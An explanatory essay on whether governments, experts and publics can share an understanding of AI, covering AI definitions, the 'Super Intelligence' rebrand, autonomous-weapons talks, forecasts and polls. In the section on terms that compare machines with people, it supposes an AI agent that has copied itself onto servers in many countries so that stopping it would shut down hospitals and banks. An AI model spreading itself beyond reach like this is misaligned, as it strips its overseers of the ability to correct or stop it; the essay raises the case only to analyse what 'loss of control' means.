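# Whether the world can reach a common understanding of AI's future and its risks

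## What is meant by a common understanding of AI?

A common understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) means agreement among governments, experts and the public on some or all of four things: what the words mean, what AI does now, what it will do in future, and which risks and benefits matter most. AI covers computer systems that write, program, translate, plan and do other work that once needed a person. People disagree about nearly every aspect of it, from what the term includes to how dangerous the technology is.

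In November 2023, the UK government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The first of its five objectives for the summit was "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI." Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and general-purpose AI means systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide variety of tasks. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They committed to building a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks" and to sustaining it as AI grew more capable.

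In July 2026, the UN released the first report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," said the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in an accompanying statement (UN, 2026). The panel had pointed out that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. A few days later, at the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Guterres told delegates that they now had "a shared base of evidence" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

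A common understanding of AI would require governments to share more than evidence. The term covers several kinds of agreement, and two governments can have one kind without the others.

### Four levels

Suppose criminals use an AI agent, a system that carries out a long series of actions with little supervision, to break into hospital networks in two countries. Officials in the first country call this an autonomous attack, because the software found the security flaws and moved from machine to machine without instructions. Officials in the second call it ordinary crime with a better tool, because a person chose the victims. So far they disagree only about what to call it. Their technical teams can still exchange records and agree on which model the criminals used, which flaws it exploited, and how much of the work people did.

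Expectations are harder to agree on, since the records concern the past. One government may think that within a year any petty criminal will be able to do the same, while the other thinks defenders will use similar systems to find and fix the flaws first. Even if they agreed on a forecast, they could still have different priorities. A country that depends heavily on digital networks might worry most about cyberattacks, while a poorer one might worry more about losing jobs to AI or having no access to it.

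A dispute over an Australian road shows how such differences combine. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) examines the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the country's far north. "Preservationists" and "Optimists" both put the environment first, but they wanted opposite things. The Preservationists believed that the road harmed the forest, while the Optimists believed that it would help, for instance by bringing tourists who would come to care about the region. "Pragmatists", who put the local community first, sided with the Optimists in wanting to keep the road open. Asking these people only what they wanted done would have missed both the priority that Preservationists and Optimists shared and the difference in priorities between Optimists and Pragmatists.

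Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish values, beliefs and policy preferences. Values correspond roughly to priorities, and beliefs to facts and expectations. The governments at Bletchley also treated policy separately. The first item on their agenda was shared understanding, and the next was for each to build its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". Guterres linked understanding and policy more closely at the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), where he said that the Global Dialogue would begin to turn science into shared action. Shared action is a much larger ambition than shared understanding, and a failure to achieve it would not prove that the understanding was missing.

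The four levels influence one another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) links how people define intelligence to the risks and policies they prioritize. People who think of intelligence as one general capacity tend to worry about a superintelligent agent pursuing its own goals, and they favor global institutions and licenses based on a system's capabilities. Those who think intelligence varies with context put more weight on democratic participation and on rules for particular uses, as in the EU's AI Act. The division is loose, and some researchers take both sets of risks seriously.

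Shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call this the "illusion of consensus". Their example is "artificial general intelligence", which researchers, companies and journalists use as if everyone meant the same thing by it, although they have very different goals in mind.

### Agreement and common knowledge

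Two governments might agree on every level without knowing it. Philosophers distinguish mutual knowledge, which each member of a group has, from common knowledge, where everyone also knows that the others know, knows that they know that, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late. Each student may think she is the only one who knows until someone says it aloud, after which they all know that the others know too.

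The encyclopedia's barbecue puzzle shows why this matters for action. Some friends have eaten spareribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face, but everyone can see at least one messy face, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook announces this anyway, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other woman were the only messy one, that woman would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once. The other woman didn't, so there must be a second messy face, and since the diner can see no other, it must be her own. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Each of them already knew that somebody was messy, but without the announcement neither could have worked out that she was.

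Governments may be in a similar position. Two rivals might each have private test results showing that AI systems can break into well-defended networks, but be unsure whether the other is equally worried. A joint statement could then change what each expects of the other, even if it gave neither any new information about AI. This is probably the best defense of summit declarations that repeat what every delegation already knew. But a statement has this effect only if the parties believe it and know that the others believe it too, which is hard to achieve with diplomatic language.

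Common knowledge does not guarantee cooperation either. In an example from David Hume, which the encyclopedia also discusses, two farmers have corn that ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, and both know they would do better by helping each other. But the farmer with the later crop reasons that her neighbor will have nothing to gain from her once his own corn is in, and so will not return the favor. Neither helps the other, and much of the corn rots. They understand their situation but have no reason to trust each other. Rival governments could likewise agree that a hurried race to build AI is dangerous and still continue it.

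### Agreement for different reasons

People can also act together without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people support it because they think humans have duties to nature, some because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. They can all back the same law without settling their deeper disagreement. Sunstein argued that judges constantly rely on such agreements because they must decide cases quickly and keep working with colleagues whose basic principles they do not share.

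Sunstein noticed that agreement can also be incomplete in the opposite direction, when people share a general principle but leave open how it applies. People who all say that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. Whoever applies the principle later, often someone who took no part in the original agreement, must then settle most of what it means in practice. Much of the Bletchley text consists of such principles. Every government present could affirm that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" without deciding whether any particular system was.

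Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They were writing about a split among researchers, between those who worry mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms and those who worry mainly about much more powerful systems to come. Such agreements suit a situation, they argued, where the underlying dispute will not end soon and some practical problem cannot wait. They suggested four areas for cooperation:

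- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate against AI-made disinformation
- limits on opaque systems that steer what people see and do

Two camps could, for example, support the same rule on publication for different reasons. One might want caution because criminals could exploit a new model, and the other because it fears the eventual open development of far more advanced systems.

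Stix and Maas point to a precedent for this kind of agreement among governments, which, unlike research communities, have armies and industries to protect. They count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one of its achievements.

Stix and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks. Because the parties never examine their differences, nobody knows in advance where the agreement will fail. Two governments might exchange reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks, one to reduce fraud and the other to get early warning of systems that people can no longer control. The arrangement could work well until the second government asked about a model that no criminal had yet used. An early agreement may also end discussions that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas warn most strongly against agreements that stop at vague principles. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because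 the parties lose the chance to debate their differences openly and get no concrete policy in return.

### Routes, and what would count as success

Governments and experts have tried five main routes to a common understanding of AI.

- **Scientific assessment:** appointed experts review what existing research shows and write it up for governments, as the UN Panel does, and as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues do in the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report).
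- **UN and summit diplomacy:** officials from many countries negotiate words that all of them can accept.
- **Track two:** unofficial experts from different countries meet to talk more freely than officials can (diplomats call talks between officials "track one", and meetings that mix the two groups "track 1.5").
- **Bilateral talks:** two governments, above all those of the United States and China, deal with each other directly.
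- **Joint measurement:** countries test systems by the same methods or pool their records of incidents, an approach that Guterres (2026), in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, urged on an audience in Shanghai.

Full agreement on everything would be a useless standard for judging these routes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. This is a fair test for facts, but it is too demanding for forecasts and does not fit priorities, which evidence alone cannot settle.

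Dryzek and Niemeyer offer a weaker standard, "meta-consensus", in which people keep their own views but accept the other side's as credible or legitimate. They describe a dialogue on AIDS policy in Colorado between gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, some of whom were campaigning against gay rights. Neither side changed its values, but after months of meetings they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit a range of moral outlooks. The activists put up with moral education in schools, and the Christians put up with sexually explicit material for gay men.

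Experts with different expectations about a risk can similarly agree on how to measure it, Bommasani notes. For instance, researchers dispute how dangerous it is to release AI models openly, but they largely accept that they should ask how much risk a release adds to what already exists.

A reasonable standard therefore differs by level:

| Level | Who has to agree | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
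| Words | Governments and technical experts | Each side can translate the other's terms, even if it keeps its own |
| Facts | Experts from rival countries, and their governments | One public account of what AI systems do, with the remaining doubts marked |
| Expectations | Experts and governments | A shared range of outcomes to prepare for, and agreement on what evidence would narrow it |
| Priorities | Governments and publics | Each side accepts the other's ranking as legitimate |

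A common understanding must also last, since one that holds only until the next election is of little use to the other countries involved. In 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025, as Bommasani recalls, her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### The case for several understandings

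Some scholars doubt that the world should want a single understanding of AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that variety is healthy where people and institutions hold different values. Their best reason is that a whole field can agree and still be wrong. Most researchers neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, for decades while industry invested heavily in "expert systems". The field recovered because a minority had kept working on the unpopular idea.

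Seeking consensus can also distort what experts report. Bommasani, who wants more consensus, concedes that critics have faulted the UN's climate panel for favoring numerical estimates of expected outcomes because they are the easiest to agree on. Extreme possibilities then get less attention. The problem could be worse with AI, because experts disagree most about extreme risks.

These objections are strongest when applied to expectations and priorities, and they are a good reason to ask for no more than the table does there. They are much weaker when applied to facts. If an AI system broke into a hospital network, it would help to have several teams check how, but it would not be healthy for two governments to permanently believe different accounts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves allow that strong consensus may become crucial when people have to act collectively, and give the climate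 crisis as their example. Their main concern is the goals of AI research, where different groups can pursue different aims at the same time, whereas countries facing the same cyberattack have less freedom to act separately.

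## Can countries agree on what the words mean?

Governments have come closer to agreeing on what an "AI system" is than on almost anything else about AI. This is largely because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a definition in May 2019 that lawmakers elsewhere borrowed, usually with a few changes.

### The definition of an AI system

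The OECD's first definition of an AI system described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". US law still uses almost the same wording.

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of AI. Objectives could now be "explicit or implicit", and people no longer had to define them. A chess program has an explicit objective, because a programmer tells it what counts as winning. A chatbot's developers train it to continue text and then to give answers that people like. Its aims come partly from that training, without anyone having written them down. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, which made clear that the definition covers systems that write text or make pictures. It also added the verb "infers", which helps to separate AI from ordinary software. A payroll program applies a formula that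 somebody typed in, while a system that predicts which employees will resign works out the pattern from past cases.

The EU's AI Act took over most of the revised wording in 2024. So did the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, in its convention on AI of the same year, which the United States also signed. The UN Panel then wrote its own version for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the OECD, EU and UN clauses. With the Council of Europe's added, they differ as follows:

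| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | makes the outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | adds content | systems "vary" in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" | same as OECD 2023 | "designed to operate" with varying autonomy; may adapt after deployment |
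| Council of Europe, 2024 | explicit or implicit | infers | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 |
| UN Panel, 2026 | not mentioned | "perceive, learn and act"; infer | adds actions | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The first four texts would sort nearly all of today's products the same way. The UN version has a different emphasis, because the panel thought current AI systems are unified by the way they "learn from experience represented by data". Suppose a tax office uses a program that combines several hundred rules, typed in by specialists, to reach conclusions that nobody listed in advance. The EU's lawmakers meant to cover systems that reason this way, but the program has learned nothing from data, so it fits the panel's description poorly. The panel did write "broadly speaking", and it was describing a field for policymakers, who would not have to decide court cases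 with its sentence.

The advantage of the panel's wording over the others is that the panel includes experts from the United States and from China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement binds no government, but it suggests that rivalry between these countries is no great obstacle to a shared description of AI.

### Do the builders disappear?

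Salvaggio objects that the newest wording leaves out the people who build AI. In 2019 the OECD mentioned human-defined objectives and systems "designed" to operate with some autonomy, which both imply that somebody made choices. The UN Panel dropped both and described systems that perceive, learn and act, as one might describe an animal. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the Panel's wording, as they copied the OECD's, and end up with policies that hold nobody responsible.

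This reading of the clause is correct, because the clause mentions no designer, developer or owner. The next sentence of the United Nations report mentions people only as the source of the texts, images and code that models learn from.

The rest of the report is hard to read as erasing human responsibility. On the same page, the panel wrote that AI concentrates capability "in the hands of a few global actors". One of the report's main headings concerns the handful of actors that have trained frontier models, and the panel noted in its summary that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Salvaggio even quotes with approval the panel's finding that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions".

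The trend is also less steady than Salvaggio suggests, since the EU put "designed to operate" back in after the OECD had removed it. And a law does not need to mention builders when it defines what they build. Traffic law can define a motor vehicle without naming its manufacturer, then give duties to manufacturers and drivers in other articles. The AI Act likewise defines the "provider" and "deployer" of a system separately from the system itself, and places most of its obligations on them.

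The rest of the objection is good drafting advice. A government that copied the UN sentence into a statute without adding anything about providers would have a gap in its law.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish the two. They use "safety" to mean preventing unintended harm, including harm from a system that stops following instructions, and "security" to mean protection against those who intend harm, such as hackers and hostile states.

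The Chinese word *anquan* covers a wide range of risks in a Chinese standards committee's 2024 framework, officially titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English. The risks listed include flawed training data, cyberattacks, AI's effects on what people think, and AI that escapes human control. Officials in Washington or London would treat many of these as matters of national security or speech regulation rather than "safety".

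If two governments promise in a joint statement to "strengthen AI safety", the English version commits them to preventing accidents, but the Chinese version arguably also commits them to protecting the state against subversion through chatbots. Both delegations could sign in good faith and not notice the problem until one cites the statement to defend a policy the other dislikes.

Translation from English into Chinese can also lose information. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to signal a focus on crime and national security and less interest in matters such as bias. A translator who used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security" would have given the institute the same Chinese name before and after the change.

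This kind of confusion is among the easiest to fix. Chinese engineers already have narrower terms, such as *wangluo anquan* for cybersecurity and *gongneng anquan* for functional safety, meaning that a machine does not cause harm by malfunctioning. Negotiators only have to notice that they need them. Experts in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security, run since 2019 by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, took this on by developing a glossary of AI terms. A glossary can record what specialists on each side mean by a word without making either side give up its own usage. But a government may still prefer to leave *anquan* broad, for example if it wants its censorship rules to count as AI safety.

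### Super Intelligence

In September 2026 the United States deliberately created a much more visible difference in vocabulary. President Donald Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. On September 22, he told the UN General Assembly that all US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". A State Department official then told American diplomats to change the term in all their documents and positions, according to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026).

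President Xi Jinping of China arrived in Washington the next day for a state visit, during which the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", where the two sides would discuss the "risks and benefits related to SI", and a communication channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI", and a channel for "AI incidents". Apart from the order of the countries and the name of the technology, the two passages are nearly identical. (The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November.)

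The governments even gave different impressions of whether they had agreed on the word. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". Asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the Chinese original, reported in 赵's *美方用"超级智能"代替"人工智能"，外交部回应* (2026), the spokesperson respected the American *tifa*, a word that Chinese officials use for a set political formulation. The spokesperson was politely leaving the formulation to the Americans, and China's own text kept "AI".

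For most purposes the difference is harmless. On September 29 Trump signed an executive order under which "Super Intelligence" (SI) means whatever US law already defines as AI. That legal definition is almost word for word the OECD's from 2019, which the OECD has since replaced. Anyone can translate between the two texts by replacing "SI" with "AI", as US agencies constantly do. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces a project as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times.

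The industry already used "superintelligence", usually to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. A spam filter counts as SI under the president's order but is nowhere near superintelligence in the industry's sense. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached superintelligence or come close to it. "SI" therefore has at least two meanings in Washington, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

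US officials who follow the order and call every AI system a "super intelligence" also need a new name for the kind that some researchers fear nobody could control. A dialogue with China on risks might be expected to cover that kind of AI.

The definition could still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If Congress narrowed SI to the most advanced systems, the American and Chinese names for the dialogue would no longer mean the same thing.

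Defining "incident", a word both governments use, would help the two countries more than settling on AI or SI. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. China's short text does not define the word either. If a Chinese bank lost money to criminals who used an American chatbot to write convincing emails, an official in Beijing would not know whether to use the channel, whichever name the countries chose for the technology.

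### Words that compare machines with people

"AI system" is relatively easy to define because one can check whether a machine takes an input and works out an output. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" are harder to define because they involve comparing machines with people, so one has to decide which people, which tasks, and how well the machine must do. The UN Panel called AI "a moving target" and listed both terms among the meanings people have sometimes given to "AI".

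OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead defines it as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten mental abilities separately, including the ability to store new long-term memories.

A future system might do most paid work better than people, but forget everything between jobs and rely on written notes. It would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by the other definition, because it lacks an ability that nearly every adult has. Both definitions are reasonable. An employment ministry would probably prefer the first, and a psychologist the second. But if two governments promised to take some precaution "once AGI arrives" with different definitions in mind, one might act years before the other and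 accuse it of breaking the promise.

"Loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, is difficult to agree on for another reason, which is that whether it has happened depends as much on the people as on the machine. Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries. Its developers could still stop it if every large cloud company shut down for a day, but that would also stop hospitals and banks. One official might say that people remain in control because they can stop the agent whenever they choose. Another would answer that control is already gone because nobody will accept that much harm. The two officials agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as "reliably".

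Whether people want to define these terms also depends on what they expect to happen. People who expect superintelligence within two years want a definition that a law can use. Those who think it a fantasy see little point in defining it, and may suspect that the definition is meant to make the idea respectable. Countries could get around this by agreeing on particular abilities instead of broad terms. For example, two governments could agree to warn each other about any system that can copy itself to outside servers without help, whatever either of them calls it.

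### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Talks on weapons that choose their own targets are the longest test of whether definitions delay diplomacy. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs, decided to discuss these weapons. They met in Geneva year after year but didn't agree to start developing rules until November 21, 2026.

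Countries have disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In 2012 the US Defense Department defined it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In 2018 China gave a far narrower description at a meeting in Geneva. The weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to switch off once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and extend its abilities beyond what people expected.

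The Harpy, an Israeli drone of the 1990s, is autonomous in the American sense but not in the Chinese sense. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the radar that sends them. It meets the American definition because no operator picks the particular radar, but it falls outside the Chinese one because it cannot learn and attacks only one kind of object.

Some of this difficulty was real. Many warships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time, and few governments wanted to outlaw these guns by accident. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and in the early years most of the machines the diplomats were discussing did not exist yet.

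But each country's definition followed its interests. A weapon that nobody can switch off and that kills at random would be of little use to any army, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China, which had bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, could support a ban on such weapons, as it did in 2018, without giving up anything it wanted to build. The United States could accept a broad definition because it opposed any ban and argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

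The parties also made progress without a definition when it required little of them. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. By late 2024 the chair of the talks was circulating a working description similar to the American one, covering systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. The parties took two more years to agree even to begin work on rules.

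This is partly because the Geneva talks run by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The UN General Assembly had the same definitions available but decides by vote. In December 2024, 166 countries there supported a resolution calling for further consultations on these weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it.

Governments that want a rule can agree on a difficult definition in little more than a year, at least when the countries with the most to lose stay out of the talks. In February 2007 a group of governments led by Norway gave up on the Geneva talks about cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and began to negotiate a ban elsewhere. How to define a cluster bomb was among their hardest questions, and their definition specified even the number and weight of the bomblets. They finished the whole treaty in about fifteen months,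 partly because the United States, Russia and China stayed away.

On this evidence, definitions account for some of the delay in roughly the first five years, and for fairly little after 2019. Nobody can divide the blame exactly, because a government that wants no rule can always ask for more work on the definition, and outsiders can't tell this from honest confusion. Still, the terms of the 2026 decision suggest that the delay has more to do with governments' interests than with definitions. The experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

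The argument over definitions may well get worse now. For thirteen years a bad definition had no consequences, but a definition in a draft rule determines which of its own weapons each government would have to give up.

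## How far apart are expectations of AI, and does argument narrow the gap?

Expectations of AI differ far more than definitions do. One small group of forecasters thinks AI could well surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. The typical specialist on a much larger panel expects AI to outperform very good professionals, a lower standard, only around 2050.

### Forecasts by specialists

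The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the larger panel. Its members include AI scientists, company leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them when AGI would arrive. To qualify as AGI, a system had to be on the market and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

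These dates sound earlier than they are because the institute asked for them on the assumption that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It had first asked how likely that was, and the median expert said 80%. An expert with the median answers therefore gives AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%.

Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misread, because a forecast of how people will vote is not a probability that something will happen. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance should think it most likely that almost nobody will say afterwards that it occurred. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an early report on one of these questions.

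The smaller group is the AI Futures Project, which became known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, 2026, gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Its six authors also thought a "superhuman AI researcher" was likely in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By this they meant roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

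Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The AI Futures Project does not require its systems to be cheap or on sale, which makes an earlier date more likely. But it requires them to beat the best people, while the panel only requires them to beat nine professionals in ten. Timing matters more, because the panel answered six months earlier, before the evidence that most influenced the AI Futures Project appeared.

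The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human would need. The median expert predicted that the best system at the end of 2026 would handle 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

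### AI company staff and the American public

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports the results. One group of questions asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not anyone used it for them.

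The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, but not about 2030:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average | 75% on average |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% yes | more than half yes |
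| US economic growth in 2030 implied by a person's answers | 5.4% (median) | 17.1% (median) |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by entering each person's answers into an economic model. Even the public's figure is roughly double the US economy's usual growth rate.

The samples were large, with 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, but not quite comparable. The adults had signed up for an online polling panel, so the survey missed people who do not use the internet. They could also answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out, and including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees had no "don't know" option, according to 박's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The employees also chose to work at an AI company and have professional and often financial reasons to believe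 in its product.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The employees therefore seem to reason about the economy in the same way as the other group, but from different estimates of how much work AI will do. Experience may be one reason their estimates differ. Among the employees, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

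### Publics in different countries

Most international polls ask how people feel about AI rather than what they expect from it. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 34% mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

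Polls suggest that people in Asia worry less about AI even though they expect more change from it. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on surveys by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos' newer 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI products and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. A Malaysian and an American official could therefore agree that AI will transform their countries, yet face publics that want opposite things from them.

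These regional attitudes change over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. In the United States, a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 people found that 52% of adults were mainly concerned about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, while only 9% were mainly excited. Americans also differ from one another about as much as countries do. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

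Much less is known about Africa. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and reports that 12% of Kenyans said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Opinions based on so little information may change quickly. In 2026, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa. GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

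Averages like these can make nations look like opposing camps because they hide the mixed feelings of individuals. When Anthropic interviewed tens of thousands of users of its Claude model in 159 countries, it found that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person. Its report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, quotes an Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts but fears losing the ability to read them unaided. People who already use a chatbot don't represent the general public, but Pew's American data also show mixed feelings, with 37% equally concerned and excited.

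### Why rational people can stay apart

In theory, reasonable people should not disagree like this for long. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. They then learn different things and revise their probabilities correctly. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two never share their evidence.

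The proof is simple. Suppose Ann's estimate of a danger is 70%, Ben's is 40%, and both estimates are common knowledge. Ben does not know exactly what Ann has seen, but because her estimate is common knowledge, it must be 70% in every case that their shared public information leaves open. The probability given the public information alone is an average over those cases, so it must also be 70%. The same reasoning applied to Ben's estimate gives 40%. They started from the same prior, so the public information cannot support two different probabilities, and the situation is impossible.

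In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people will agree after a finite number of rounds if they take turns announcing their probabilities and revise them after each announcement. Ben learns something about Ann's evidence from her "70%", she learns something about his from his reply, and so on.

Real disputes about AI break the theorem's assumptions, because people make mistakes in reasoning and suspect each other of exaggerating. Even if everyone were honest and perfectly logical, they could still disagree because they don't share a prior. Some people start from the fact that humanity has survived every technology so far, and others from the thought that no species has ever built anything more intelligent than itself.

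Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% probability is odds of 1 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

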